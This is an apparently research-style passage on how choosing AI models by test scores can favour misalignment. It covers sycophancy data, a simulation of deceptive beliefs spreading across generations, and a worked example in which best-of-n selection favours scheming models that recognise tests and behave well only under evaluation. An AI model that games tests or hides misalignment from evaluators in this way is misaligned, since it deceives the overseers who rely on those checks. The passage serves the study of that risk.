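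The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. The largest increase in the comparison, 7.8 points, came from a method that asks the model to improve a single draft and involves no selection among candidates. The effect also depended heavily on earlier training. In a comparison of Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in models without instruction training and lowered it by 0.2 points in models with it.

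These experiments selected answers for training, but the proposition applies equally to a developer choosing among trained models. The developer could train models from several seeds, score them on the selection test, measure their misalignment in some other way, and check whether misalignment falls as the score rises. With only a handful of runs, the developer could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

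Selection also helps only if the candidate models differ in safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on sets of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general instructions, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of that range came from randomness in how the models wrote their answers. Fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness over the starting model in every case, so a developer would probably gain more by changing the fine-tuning recipe than by picking the safest seed.

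### Selection over many generations

If developers build each generation of models from the ones that tested best, the test's errors can accumulate. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates this with a population of models, each holding a set of "beliefs". Every belief has a true value, positive or negative, and a separate effect on the test score. A belief is deceptive if its true value is negative but it raises the score. In each generation, models with higher scores leave more copies.

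In the simplest version, the outcome depended mainly on the correlation between score and true value. With no correlation, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from a quarter at the start to 35% in the final population. With perfect correlation, the final population had no deceptive beliefs. The final test scores were almost the same in both cases, so a developer watching only the scores couldn't have told the two populations apart.

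Stronger selection brought the population to its final state sooner but barely changed that state. This fits the proposition, in which the slope between score and misalignment determines the direction the population moves and the amount of selection determines how far.

In another version, Eicher drew beliefs from three groups: good ones that scored well, neutral ones that scored slightly above zero, and harmful ones that scored as well as the good ones. When the harmful group supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the final population was deceptive. Part of that increase occurs because the final figure counts any belief with a negative value and a positive score as deceptive, even one from the neutral or good group.

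In Eicher's simulation, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the simulation combined a test that became more accurate, questions that changed over time, and random changes to the models' beliefs. The beliefs are pairs of numbers, so the results follow from the simulation's assumptions and don't measure how often real models hold deceptive beliefs.

### Models that game the test

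Some alignment researchers apply the same reasoning to a model's motivations. Training favors motivations that lead to high reward. Developers then inspect the results, decide which models to release, and adjust the training. This second step, which the researchers call *developer iteration*, is also a selection pressure, and it can work against the pressure from training.

A test that credibly offers a high reward for doing something harmful could catch a model that pursues reward by any means, because the model would take the offer. A model that mainly aims to be released would refuse, and so would a *scheming* model, which behaves well during training and testing in order to gain power later for some other goal. Safety testing therefore removes many kinds of misaligned model but tends to favor these two, unless developers can identify them reliably.

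Such a model must also be able to recognize tests. If it mistakes a test for a real opportunity to misbehave, developers will catch it, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will behave well. But a model that recognizes tests is a realistic worry. Anthropic cautions in a post about its own audits that a model may behave differently when it recognizes an evaluation.

Suppose a training recipe produces aligned models 10% of the time, openly misaligned models 85% of the time, and models that game the test 5% of the time. The openly misaligned models score lowest, and the models that game the test score highest because they give exactly the answers that earn points. The developer trains n models and keeps the one with the top score.

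| Models trained (n) | Aligned | Openly misaligned | Games the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 44% | 23% |
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 45 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 100 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

Testing more models and releasing the best scorer raises the chance of getting an aligned model up to about ten models, after which the chance falls. At 45 models, where the divergence from the base distribution is at most 3.8 nats, the developer is no more likely to get an aligned model than by training one and releasing it untested.

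Accepting the first model that reaches a fixed score works better here than taking the top scorer. If the developer retries until a model scores at least as well as the aligned ones do, 15% of runs qualify, and two-thirds of those are aligned, however long the search takes. In practice, though, developers usually try to push scores as high as they can.

The diagnostic that Africa and Mani propose is hard to use here because a developer has to know which models are misaligned to plot misalignment against score, and models that game one test may also game the measure used to check it. Measured misalignment would then keep falling up to the highest scores, while actual misalignment rose there. Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, which they expect to be a coherent, goal-directed kind of misalignment. In their experiments, coherent faults such as sycophancy were the ones that tended to grow.

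The best available check is a test that was not used in training or selection and that differs from the tests that were. Keeping a test out of training can be difficult. The post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that developers can accidentally apply training pressure to behavior they meant to leave untouched, for instance by training on examples that resemble their honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) After such an accident, a good result on the test is weaker evidence, and the developer may not know it.

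The chance of selecting a model that games the test depends on how common such models are in the base distribution, as well as on how well they score. If one run in 10,000 produces such a model, then by the factor-n limit the best of ten runs will be one at most one time in 1,000. Training against the test has no such limit, and it can turn an openly misaligned model into one that passes.
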